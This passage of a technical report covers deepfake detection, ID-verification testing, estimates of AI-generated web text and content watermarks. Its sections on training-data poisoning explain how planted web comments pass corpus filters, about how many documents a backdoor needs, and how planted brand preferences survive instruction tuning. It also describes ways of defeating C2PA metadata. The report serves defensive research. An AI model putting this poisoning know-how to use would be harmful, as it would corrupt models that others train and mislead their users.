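These vendors had good results to advertise, so they do not represent the market. A lower APCER can also come with more rejections of genuine applicants. If 100 of 100,000 applicants are attackers, the Paravision rates would let in about 2 of them and reject fewer than 500 genuine applicants, while the Identy.io rates would let in no attackers and reject about 6,000 genuine applicants. This comparison assumes that real attackers resemble the testers, and the 0% still needs an upper limit that depends on the number of trials.

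An average APCER can also be low even when one kind of attack is effective. If a laboratory tries ten kinds of mask equally often, and nine never work while the tenth works half the time, the average is 5%, but a fraudster who discovers the tenth will succeed half the time. The 53% that DHS reported for the most successful kind of attack is therefore more worrying than most of the averages.

Document validators made very different trade-offs. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that Incode's system rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.79% of fraudulent ones, while Microblink's rejected 3.15% and accepted 0.88%. Five of the seven systems accepted more fraudulent documents than the threshold allowed.

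*Inside DHS's RIVR* (Singal, 2026) explains that the forgeries in the document test were physical objects, which the testers photographed with smartphones. The results therefore do not show how well these systems detect generated images of documents. DHS announced a second round in September 2026. It explicitly covers deepfakes and generated documents, according to *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026). Document vendors can choose to have their systems tested on digitally generated or altered images. A separate experimental track covers deepfakes of faces. Applications for it are due to open in December, and testing is due to continue into 2027.

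In the deepfake track, each vendor contributes 1,000 images that its own detector catches but that others may miss. This is an easy way to collect difficult fakes, although each vendor should be scored only on images from other contributors. Fakes that every participating detector misses cannot enter the test this way, so the data that DHS is requesting from other organisations matters too. Because the track compares detectors on collections of deepfakes, it tests how well they judge content, but not whether an app notices a replaced camera feed.

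In the second round, a system error on a fraudulent document counts as a detection, and an error on a genuine document counts as a false rejection. This rule is sensible because a real service would probably refuse to proceed in both cases. But a high detection rate may be partly due to software that often fails, so buyers should also look at the error rate.

### What a laboratory certificate covers

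Certification schemes use these measurements to pass or fail products. The revision history in FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025) shows that in 2021 the organisation limited the share of presentation attacks a product could accept to 15% for Level 1 and 7% for Level 2. The limit on rejecting genuine users had been 5% since 2020. FIDO has since added requirements to version 5.0 of its face verification scheme, with more test subjects at Level 2 and lower limits for false acceptance and false rejection.

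A liveness certificate does not cover injection attacks, which have a separate European specification, CEN/TS 18099. Its latest edition, listed in Sweden as SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), excludes presentation attack testing and the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure elements, the protected chips that hold a device's keys. An international counterpart, ISO/IEC 25456, has the same exclusions and is still a working draft, according to ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection*. A buyer who relies on a phone's secure chip therefore needs separate evidence that the chip and its keys are sound.

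Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored article about a testing laboratory, explains how the injection levels work. Testers weight each attack by the time, expertise and access it requires, and higher test levels include attacks with higher weights. They attack the whole system, and a block by any component counts. This is closer to real use than testing a detector alone.

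The weights can fall as tools improve. An attack that once required an expert may become easy enough to belong to a lower level, and a certificate issued before that change does not show whether the system can stop it. The buyer should therefore ask for the test date and the list of attacks as well as the level.

ISO has also registered a project on testing biometric deepfake detection, but the project's scope excludes the security of the overall system. For at least the next few years, buyers will probably have to combine separate reports on liveness, injection and content.

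### Voice checks

Banks and call centres also verify customers by voice. ASVspoof is a series of public challenges in which research teams build software to separate genuine speech from generated or converted speech. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth challenge, which used crowdsourced recordings from many more speakers and acoustic conditions than before. The organisers also crowdsourced the attacks, tested them against substitute detectors, and included adversarial attacks for the first time.

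The training data contains speech from eight text-to-speech systems, and the evaluation data contains sixteen attacks, which include text-to-speech, voice conversion and adversarial attacks. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) adds that the recordings passed through various kinds of compression to imitate transmission and storage. None of the sixteen attacks appears in the training data, as *BreathNet* (2026) notes, so the challenge tests generator shift directly. The attacks significantly compromised the organisers' baseline systems, but the submitted systems did substantially better.

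A common measure in these challenges is the equal error rate (EER), which is the share of fakes a detector misses when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags the same share of genuine recordings. Testers need the correct labels for the test data to find this threshold, and a bank has no such labels for future calls.

Suppose the scores of genuine and fake voices follow two bell curves of equal width, and the EER is 5%. A new telephone system then lowers every score by one standard deviation, so the detector rates every voice as more genuine. The EER is still 5%, because the tester can move the threshold. But a bank that keeps its old threshold now accepts 26% of the fakes. An equal shift in the opposite direction would make it reject 26% of genuine customers. *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* (2026) examines this problem with reusing thresholds in speech deepfake detectors.

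Benchmark scores can also fail to hold on other data. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Müller and colleagues in which detectors with 99% accuracy on ASVspoof data had an equal error rate (EER) above 50% on data from elsewhere, which is worse than guessing. That result predates ASVspoof 5. The 2026 paper also notes that most research uses neutral read speech and that most detectors need the whole recording to judge it. A bank that has to decide during a call should test its detector on short pieces of real telephone speech, including speech from upset customers.

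### Reported attacks

In August 2026, Spanish police announced the arrest of a man in Murcia whom they accuse of attacking the video checks of a company that issues electronic certificates. According to Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA*, he made 38 attempts using the identities of more than 30 real people. On video calls, he allegedly showed the camera a forged national ID card while software altered the video to make his face match its portrait, and used coloured lights to imitate the card's security features.

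The deepfake software lagged during one call, and the company's staff saw the man's own face for about a second. The company had also reported a series of suspicious requests. Investigators later linked the suspect to over 320 phone lines on 24 devices, which suggests that comparing requests by device could have revealed the pattern earlier. Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026) reports that police have not said how many attempts succeeded.

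The case shows that one person can repeatedly attack a commercial service with human staff in this way. We can't tell from it how often such attacks succeed, because nobody knows how many similar attempts went unnoticed. Persistent attackers are also more likely to be caught. If each attempt has a 2% chance of exposing the fraudster, someone who makes 38 attempts has a 54% chance of exposure, while someone who makes two has a 4% chance. People with better software, whose masks fail less often, are even less likely to appear in police reports.

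In a second Spanish case, with no reported use of deepfakes, a group advertised false jobs, asked applicants for video recordings and copies of their IDs, and then opened betting accounts in their names. Investigators found 37 victims, according to La Voz de Galicia's *Desarticulan una trama con 37 víctimas que suplantaba identidades para hacer apuestas* (2026). The investigation began only after one victim received a tax demand for gambling gains in 2024 that he had never made. If the group submitted the applicants' own videos, a deepfake detector would have had nothing to detect, because the faces and voices were genuine.

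Industry forecasts are weaker evidence than either case. Biometric Update and Goode Intelligence publish a market report on injection detection. They forecast that attempts will rise from 122 million in 2026 to more than 301 million in 2028, leading to over 4 billion checks a year. Biometric Update misreported the 4 billion checks as 4 billion attacks in its article on the European experts.

### Authenticating the capture

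Because deepfakes keep improving, some developers now try to verify how a picture was taken as well as what it shows. One method is a random challenge. Stephanie Schuckers, a biometrics researcher at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, described a version at the FIDO conference in which the phone displays shapes in a random order and the software looks for their reflections in the user's eyes. With four possible shapes and five displays, a prepared recording would have a 1 in 4⁵ (1,024) chance of matching, or about 0.1%.

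This should stop someone who replays a victim's job application video. It is less certain to stop live face-swapping, because the attacker can see the screen and software might add the reflections in real time. Schuckers said the method "really raises the bar", which is plausible, but the method needs independent tests against people who know how it works. Simpler challenges, such as asking the person to turn their head, offer less protection because a live impostor can follow the instruction.

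Her laboratory also compared face-swapping apps. One app's output matched the target person in every frame of a video, while another's matched in none. She found that most benchmark datasets for training detectors contain fakes that do not match their target. The face-matching step would reject such fakes anyway, so a detector trained on them may learn mainly from attacks that pose no threat. Developers should therefore run every fake in the training set through a face matcher and record the result.

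Another method is device attestation, in which the server sends a fresh random number to the phone and a protected chip signs it together with a statement about the device and the app. The server checks the signature before trusting the pictures. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old response. Attestation can reveal an altered app or an imitation phone, but it will also succeed when a genuine phone films a mask, so the service still needs a liveness check. The European experts consider attestation in the camera's own firmware technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon, and many consumer cameras remain unprotected. Signed camera metadata applies a similar idea to stored files.

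A service can also rely less on pictures by accepting a credential signed by the issuing authority. Kimery (2026) reports in *Login.gov adds mobile driver’s licenses as AI fraud reshapes federal identity proofing* that Login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, has added mobile driver's licences for this purpose. Victor Mendez of the identity company Verifyo argues that deepfakes become irrelevant when the service checks a signature instead of a face. That is true only if the authority gave the credential to the right person. The man in Murcia was allegedly trying to obtain digital signatures in other people's names. If he had deceived an issuer into giving him a certificate, every signature he made with it would have passed the check.

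These methods exclude some genuine customers. Attestation may fail on old phones, modified devices and ordinary webcams, and a mobile licence requires a compatible phone and an authority that issues mobile licences. Active challenges take time and can be difficult for people with limited movement or poor eyesight. If one in four legitimate users already fails to complete a process, a service that adds a new check also needs to offer another route, such as an appointment in person. That route needs its own fraud controls because attackers will otherwise choose it.

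The privacy risk comes mainly from what the service stores. Linking 38 attempts to one person requires device identifiers, phone numbers and perhaps face data from every applicant, and nearly all applicants are honest. Stored face videos are also the same kind of material that the false employers collected from their victims. A service can reduce this risk by deleting the video soon and keeping the challenge, the attestation result, the scores, the software version and a scrambled device identifier for longer. It then can't test a new detector on old videos unless some customers agree to let it keep theirs.

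An insurer could use the same methods for damage photographs. Its app could take the pictures directly instead of accepting files, ask for a randomly chosen angle, and record how long the customer took to respond. A fraudster might be able to generate the requested view, but would have to do it quickly and get the image past the app's protection against injection. These checks would not stop a fraudster who photographed a printed picture of a dent, so the insurer would also need a liveness check for cars, perhaps a short video that shows how reflections move across the metal.

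## Measurements of generated content on the web and in training corpora

Developers who train models on web pages have to collect the pages before they can estimate how many a model wrote. Recent estimates for text range from 10% to nearly 50%, mainly because the researchers counted different pages.

### A survey of 5.1 million pages

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* covers 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, from January 2019 to August 2026. It counts a page only if software can extract at least 500 characters of main text from it, which was possible for 58% of captured pages. By August 2026, an estimated 23.6% of the counted pages contained text that a model had written or edited, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

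A simple random sample would contain very few pages from the best-connected sites. The researchers therefore ranked sites by PageRank, which gives a site a high score when many high-scoring sites link to it, and divided them into six tiers. From each snapshot they drew up to 20,000 sites, including all of the roughly 900 in the top tier, and picked pages at random within each site. They weighted the results to match the number of pages of each kind in the whole snapshot.

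| Pages | Share with generated or edited text, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Most central sites | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |
| Under 150 words | 15.2% |

The top tier includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, while the two lowest include the websites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. Most of each gap remained when the researchers compared groups with the same mix of other characteristics. They report that the two lowest tiers account for about 79% of the growth since 2021, only moderately more than their 70.5% share of the pages.

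Crawling only the top tier would roughly halve the share of generated text, which would cut the error floor in Dohmatob and colleagues' regression model to about a quarter of its value. It would also exclude 97% of the pages.

### How much the estimate depends on the detectors

The researchers ran Open Pangram, a detector trained on labelled examples, on every page. On pages with English text, they also ran Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to language models. They then corrected the counts for missed items and false alarms using the formula from the theory of detection, but with separate error rates for different kinds of page.

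To measure false alarms, they used 30 snapshots from before 2022, when models wrote very little of the web. They set the detectors' thresholds to flag 1% of human text in benchmarks, but Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the old English pages and 28.5% of the old pages that mixed English with another language. These flags clustered on particular sites, so the detector may have been reacting to page templates. A commercial detector from the same company flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram flagged, so the flags on old pages were almost certainly mistakes. A developer who relied on the benchmark rate of 1% would have badly overcounted generated pages, and should instead measure the false-alarm rate on old pages from the same sources.

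Sensitivity is harder to establish because nobody has labelled the generated pages in the crawl. On benchmarks, Open Pangram caught 72% of fully generated English texts but only 36% of generated texts in other languages. The estimate for pages without English is therefore less certain, and ranged from 13.3% to 18.4% under different assumptions.

The two detectors also disagree about recent pages. Binoculars flagged only 8–13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in the latest snapshots, although it caught 34–73% of the AI text in benchmarks. The statistical model accounts for this by assuming that Binoculars misses most generated text on the web, so the estimate depends mainly on Open Pangram. The fitted rates imply that Open Pangram catches over 90% of generated English pages. If its true sensitivity on the web is closer to 72%, the estimate for English is too low.

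An increase in flags could mean more generated pages or more false alarms. The researchers assumed that each detector's error rates changed once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. The versions of the model that kept this assumption and let the generated share change over time gave totals of 22.3% to 24.2%. A version with no change in error rates gave 27.7% but fitted the data much worse. When the researchers let the false positive rate keep drifting in a smaller pilot, the total fell to between 9% and 22%.

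The published interval of 22.9% to 24.4% therefore greatly understates the uncertainty, though "roughly a quarter" is a reasonable reading of the evidence. The recent acceleration is the least certain part, because the pilot attributed the late rise to false positives. Testing the detector on a few thousand pages from 2026 that are known to be written by people would help settle the matter by showing whether the false positive rate has changed.

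### Why other studies report 10%, 35% or nearly half

For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center ran Open Pangram on 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl. Dolezal and colleagues (2026) studied pages newly saved by the Internet Archive, and the search-marketing company Graphite studied online articles. The table gives the Dolezal and Graphite results as summarised in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*.

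| Study | Pages counted | Correction for detector errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | All pages with enough text, in any language | Missed items and false alarms | 23.6%, August 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | None | 10%, July 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | None | 35%, July 2026 |
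| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, one per site | None | About 35%, mid-2025 |
| Graphite | New English articles | False alarms only | Nearly half, early 2026 |

Much of the difference comes from pages written before ChatGPT, which are still in every crawl and can't contain its text. Pew's two figures are consistent if a little over a quarter of English pages are newer than ChatGPT. The 35% figure is less certain. According to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date. At most about 1,500 of the 10,000 pages from July 2026 could therefore count towards the 35% figure, and sites that date their pages may not be typical.

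The studies of new pages also differ in how heavily they weight small sites. Dolezal and colleagues took one page per site, so a dog-walking service counted as much as a national newspaper. Because less central sites contain more generated text, this probably raised their figure somewhat.

Pew's 10% is harder to reconcile with the larger survey's 32.8% for English-only pages, since both come from the same detector and the same archive. Correcting for detector errors raises Pew's figure only to 13%, assuming a false positive rate of 1% (about what Pew found on pages from before ChatGPT) and a sensitivity of 72%.

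Pew used a different threshold and did not restrict its sample to pages with at least 500 characters of main text. The larger survey estimates that its detector would flag 13–19% of pages if it skipped text extraction and included every English page. It describes this range as bracketing Pew's result, but Pew's figure of 10% lies below it. The threshold may explain the remaining difference, because Pew chose one that made Open Pangram agree closely with the commercial version.

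Both studies nevertheless rank the domain endings similarly. In Pew's 2026 samples, the detector flagged 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. The .gov figure comes from 5 flagged pages out of 669. A developer choosing which sources to trust can rely on the ranking more than on the percentages.

The studies also seem to differ on the trend. Graphite found that the generated share of new articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026, while the larger survey found that growth in generated content across the whole web had sped up. The generated share of all pages can rise even when the share of new pages is stable. For example, if a fifth of all pages are replaced each year and half of the new ones are generated, an overall share of 15% rises to 22% after one year and to about 28% after two.

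But growth slows in this example, so it can't explain an acceleration. Other kinds of page may be catching up with articles, owners may be rewriting old pages with AI, or sites may be adding pages faster than before. The acceleration could also come partly from the false alarms discussed above.

Counting typical AI words is a poor substitute for a detector. Bestvater and colleagues tracked a list of such words, including "delve", "tapestry" and "pivotal", on pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Their frequency rose from 12 to 26 uses per 10,000 words between early 2023 and early 2024, but was still 26 in 2026. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of .com pages that the detector flagged rose from 3.8% to 9.4%. Newer models may use these words less, or people may have learned to remove them. A filter built on such a list in 2024 would have missed most of the later growth.

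All of these figures are for text, not for photographs or recordings on the same pages. An insurer that wants to know how many of the car pictures in its crawl are generated would need its own survey, and the same design would work. The insurer would run a detector on a random sample of pictures from each kind of website, then measure the detector's false alarms on old and recent photographs of known origin and its sensitivity on pictures from current generators.

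### Comments under other people's pages

The share of generated text in a training corpus may differ from the quarter measured in the crawl, because curation removes most pages. Curation may even raise the share, since developers of English models keep mainly English pages and often prefer longer ones, and both English pages and longer pages contain more generated text than average.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, follow planted text through curation. They consider someone who posts comments under many other people's web pages in the hope that a future model will learn from them. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

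P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(text is extracted) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

For the first probability, the researchers searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment systems on 3.4%. They planted comments in saved pages, not on real websites, by replacing existing comments. The extraction software kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

They then applied the filters of Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Of the remaining pages, 28.8% passed general rules about length, repetition and similar features. Of those, 40.4% passed the English filter, and 47.1% of those passed the quality filter, which gives 5.5% overall. With their original comments, 7.2% of the pages passed, so most rejections were due to the rest of the page.

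The 0.13% is the chance for a page chosen at random. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus, the number that was enough for a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The first factor, whether a page has a comment section, offers little protection because anyone can check it. Among pages that have one, the chance is about 4%.

These estimates come from one pipeline, and the 3.4% may be too high because a saved page doesn't show every spam filter or moderator. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments, so stricter default settings there could reduce the first factor across much of the web.

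The method can also show that content cannot enter a corpus by a particular route. Scripts usually load the text of automatically placed advertisements after the page itself has loaded. Common Crawl does not run those scripts, so planted advertisements would not reach a corpus built from it, though they could reach one built with a crawler that runs them.

### What happens to a planted preference

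To measure the effect on models, Graf and colleagues mixed short statements that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, into the training data. They trained models of five sizes and tested how strongly each preferred the favoured company on new questions. They then instruction-tuned the models, which means training them further on example requests and answers, using data with no planted text. The table shows how much the preference increased over that of a clean model when 0.1% of the training tokens were planted.

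| Model size | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | +18.6 points | +7.4 points |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The smallest model kept about 40% of the planted preference, and the two largest kept less than 15%. The test had only 20 questions for each of three pairs of companies, so the difference between the two largest models could easily be due to chance.

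Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend for agent backdoors, which survived clean training better in larger models. This may be because instruction tuning repeatedly trains a model to answer ordinary questions, which can overwrite a general preference but does not activate a backdoor.

The experiments do not show that a few hundred comments would change a model's preferences. The lowest share that Graf and colleagues tested was 0.001% of the tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of average length for the largest model. That share raised the largest model's preference by 11.2 points before instruction tuning and 2.3 points after.

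### Text that websites serve to crawlers

Some website owners now serve generated material to AI crawlers, usually because they object to their work being used for training. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) studied two kinds of tool. A tarpit sends the crawler into an endless maze of generated pages to waste its time. Poison Fountain, a data-poisoning service, supplies fluent text and code with deliberate errors.

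The researchers looked for the output of these tools at eight web addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. Common Crawl had stored 564 different documents from three of them in the first six months of 2026, including 495 from a tarpit called Nepenthes and only 14 from Poison Fountain. The main count excludes another 4,353 documents from two sites run by the developer of a tarpit called Iocaine, because nobody had disclosed those sites on Reddit. Even the combined total is tiny compared with the billions of pages that Common Crawl captures in a single snapshot.

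At least one Nepenthes page has reached a published training corpus. A search of more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text, found a Nepenthes page that combined the Red Sox, the Dutch and the population of Las Vegas in one sentence. FineWeb's language filter had rated the page as English with 98.5% confidence. Common Crawl had stored 36 Nepenthes pages in the snapshots searched, and a reconstruction of FineWeb's filters let through 3% of such pages, so about one would be expected to reach the corpus.

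Poison Fountain may be more harmful because its errors are harder to notice. Three researchers checked 164 of its code files and found that 66.5% had at least one defect, such as reversed logic or misuse of a real programming interface. They also ran a larger sample of the code through a reconstruction of the filters for StarCoder2, a model trained on source code. The filters passed 93.6% of the poisoned files and 95.0% of unfiltered files from GitHub. Among the checked files that passed, 65.2% were defective, so filtering hardly changed the defect rate.

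Those filters apply to code from public repositories, whereas Poison Fountain sends its files to web crawlers. The study shows what would happen if someone uploaded the files to a repository, but does not measure how often anyone does. Zhang and colleagues also did not train any models on the material, so its effect on a finished model is unknown.

For text, the result depended heavily on the pipeline. The table shows how much of each kind of text passed three public sets of filters.

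| Text | FineWeb filters | C4 filters | DCLM filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered web pages, all languages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The DCLM filters also removed nearly all of the genuine documentation, which most of Poison Fountain's text imitates, so the first row does not show that they recognise poison. The poisoned text's pass rates look high next to those of ordinary web pages partly because only 28% of those pages were in English. If almost none of the non-English pages passed the FineWeb filters, about 31% of the English pages did, compared with 13% of the poisoned text.

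The DCLM classifier, which rates writing quality, did no better. Used alone, it passed 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text but only 11.2% of ordinary English pages from the crawl.

### Filters that judge form

In both studies, the filters checked a document's language, layout, length and resemblance to good writing, but not whether its claims were true or who had written them. A false claim in a comment under an excellent article could therefore pass, as could a program that looks correct but has reversed logic.

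Rewriting pages with a language model does not solve this. Graf and colleagues found that it removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. A developer who rewrites discarded pages, as Nguyen and colleagues did, should therefore check facts first, while the pages still show signs of where they came from.

Language models do not yet find errors reliably either. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions as the human checkers. The models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human checkers' agreement with each other was 0.92. Running the code is a better check when someone has written tests for it, and software can at least confirm that the functions the code calls exist.

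Blocking known sources works more often than matching copies. All three addresses in the main count had been disclosed publicly, so a developer could have blocked them. Matching copies would not have worked for Poison Fountain, which generates a new document for every request. The crawler should also limit the number of pages it takes from each site. In a test on a local copy of a tarpit, a crawler still had 5,053 addresses left to visit after 1,500 requests. On an ordinary site of similar design, it ran out of addresses after 395 requests.

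To handle comments, the pipeline has to record which part of a page each passage came from. Most extraction software merges the article and the comments into one text, so the developer can't later remove the comments or give them less weight. Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing snapshots of the same page and treating newly added comments as a higher risk. An insurer that collects repair advice from car forums would lose much of its material if it dropped every comment, but it could keep them and check any claim about prices or safety against the manufacturer's manual.

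## Audits of signed metadata and watermarks

Filters based on a document's form can only estimate where it came from. The company that makes a camera or a generator can instead mark each file at creation to show its origin, either by attaching signed metadata or by putting a watermark, a signal that software can recognise later, into the content itself.

### How content credentials work

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Metadata in this format is called content credentials. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes its basic unit, the manifest, as a set of signed assertions about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. The process has five steps:

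1. The camera or program writes the assertions, for example that a certain camera took the picture, or that a generative model made it.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the bytes it covers, and stores this with the assertions. The hash binds them to one particular file.
3. It signs the result with a private key. A certificate links that key to a company or device.
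4. If someone edits the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds a new manifest with its own hash and signature, and keeps the old manifest as a record of the earlier version.
5. A verifier recalculates the hash, checks the signatures, and looks for the signers' certificates, or the authorities that issued them, on a list it trusts.

Someone without the signing key cannot forge a signature but can delete the manifest, which leaves a picture that looks the same as one that never had a manifest.

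### One photograph from camera to crawler

Suppose a driver photographs a dented door, crops the picture, and posts it on a social network, where a crawler finds it.

| Step | What the verifier finds | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The phone takes and signs the picture | One valid manifest | A device with this key signed the file, and the covered bytes have not changed since |
| The driver crops it in supporting software | Two linked manifests | The editing software signed this version and recorded a crop |
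| Or the driver crops it in other software | A hash that doesn't match, or no manifest | The file changed after signing, or nothing at all |
| The network compresses the upload | Usually no manifest | Nothing |
| The crawler downloads the network's copy | Usually no manifest | Nothing |

Often a photo's chain of signed metadata never starts. Magnet Forensics' *C2PA and media authentication* explains that only a handful of phone makers have built the C2PA standard into their hardware, and that users have to switch it on before taking the picture. If unsupported software then processes the file, the chain breaks and nobody can repair it.

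When a reporter at The Decoder saved a video from OpenAI's generator Sora with the site's download button, the credentials stayed in the file, but saving it with a right-click produced a copy without them.

### Unchanged, signed and true

A valid result is easy to over-interpret because it seems to show that the file is unchanged since signing, that a known party signed it, and that its content is true.

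A signature guarantees only that the hashed bytes of a file are unchanged. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves the GPS position out of the hash so that the owner can remove it later for privacy. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) inserted a false position into a signed picture, and a validator displayed it without detecting the change. They could also replace the timestamp from an outside authority, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. An insurer should therefore not rely on these fields alone to decide whether a dent is older than the policy.

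A valid signature shows that someone used a certain key, possibly in a way the key's owner did not intend. The photographer Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III would sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Golaszewski and colleagues reported in April 2026 that Adobe's inspection tool still showed the signature as valid, while another tool showed it as invalid. Neither tool reported the revocation. The C2PA specifications make revocation checks optional for privacy reasons.

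A valid signature, like an accurate label, does not prove that what a picture shows is real. For example, a camera will sign a photograph of a printed image of a fake dent.

Genuine files can fail the check too. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. A pipeline should therefore check credentials when a file arrives and store the result with the date and validator version.

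These demonstrations don't show how often anyone forges credentials in practice. Golaszewski and colleagues consider the cryptography sound and attribute the weaknesses to how the specifications use it. They advise against relying on C2PA for legal evidence or journalism. Using the standard to sort a training crawl is less risky because one forged signature does little harm, unless someone is deliberately poisoning the data.

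### A watermark made of word choices

Text loses its metadata as soon as someone copies and pastes it, so a mark has to be in the words themselves. In one common design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to split the vocabulary into two random halves before the model chooses each token. It then slightly raises the probability of every token in one half. After "a deep", for example, it may favour "dent" over "scratch". Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can reconstruct the splits and count the favoured tokens.

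In text without the watermark, each token has a 50% chance of being in the favoured half. A text of 200 tokens should therefore contain about 100 favoured ones, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7. If it contains 130, then

z = (130 − 100) / √50 = 4.2

Fewer than 1 in 50,000 unmarked texts would score this high by chance. That rate follows from the random split and hardly depends on who wrote the text, whereas a detector's false positive rate can differ greatly between writers. But the calculation assumes the tokens are independent, so the software should count repeated phrases only once.

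A crawler needs a stricter threshold because it checks so many texts. At z = 4.2, it would wrongly flag over 10,000 of a billion unmarked texts, while at z = 6 it would flag about one. If 65% of a text's n tokens are favoured, as in the example, z is 0.3√n, so the text must have about 400 tokens to reach z = 6.

Editing weakens the signal. If someone replaces half of the 200 tokens with their own words, the expected number of favoured tokens falls to 115 at most, and z to about 2.1. The generator can also do little to favour particular tokens when only one fits, as in a number plate or a quoted policy clause.

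*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has announced that future Claude models will watermark their text. The company says the mark adds no hidden characters and cannot identify a user. Critics argue that watermarking must make the writing worse because it influences word choice. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking, replies that quality suffers only in very short texts, for which the drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Many accident descriptions are shorter than that, so an insurer should not expect to find a watermark in them.

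A model trained on watermarked text should in principle inherit a weak form of the watermark, because it learns which tokens tend to follow which. If the new model chose tokens from the secret half 51% of the time, the preference would be undetectable in a text of 200 tokens, but the expected z would reach 4.2 at about 44,000 tokens. The actual preference could be much smaller, since it depends on how much of the training data had the same watermark and how well the model learned thousands of separate splits. Only someone with the key could run this test, so a developer checking a model for contamination would need help from the company that made the watermark.

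### Watermarks in pictures and sound

The same statistics work for pictures. Suppose software raises or lowers the brightness of a million pixels by one level out of 256, following a secret random pattern of pluses and minuses. To find the mark, a detector multiplies each pixel's difference from the average brightness by +1 or −1 according to the pattern, and averages the results. It should get about 1 for a marked picture and about 0 for an unmarked one. If pixel brightness has a standard deviation of 50 levels, the detector's average has a standard deviation of only 50/√1,000,000 = 0.05, so a marked picture should score about 20 standard deviations above an unmarked one.

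Cropping the picture to a third would still leave about 11.5 standard deviations, if the detector can identify which part of the pattern remains. Compression is a bigger threat to this simple scheme because it discards the fine detail that contains the pattern.

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) describes two alternatives. Software can put the mark into the mathematical components that compression works with, which is more robust but takes more computing. Or the developer can build a pattern into the random noise from which a diffusion model starts, so the mark is part of the picture from the beginning. An audio watermark can spread a pattern over many moments or frequencies, too faintly for listeners to notice.

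SynthID is Google's watermark for images, audio and video that its AI tools generate or alter. According to the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026), OpenAI has also adopted SynthID, while Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal. EBU's journalists found that Google's detector could miss the watermark in a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image.

### No mark, therefore genuine?

A developer could safely treat an unmarked item as genuine only if every generator marked its output, every mark survived until the crawler found the item, and the crawler could read every kind of mark.

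### Generators that leave no mark

Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators in 2025, making at least two images with each. They found machine-readable marks in images from 19 generators (38%), five of which marked only some of their images. Twelve generators used metadata, including five with C2PA credentials, and eight used an invisible watermark. One used both.

The study found watermarks in 8 of the 10 systems whose companies had built both the model and the app, but in only 11 of the other 40. Many of those 40 ran on models from companies that add watermarks in their own products, but often produced images without them. The study could have missed some watermarks, because the researchers found public detection software for only two kinds. It also counted systems rather than images, so the marked share of all generated images could be higher than 38% if the largest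 services mark theirs.

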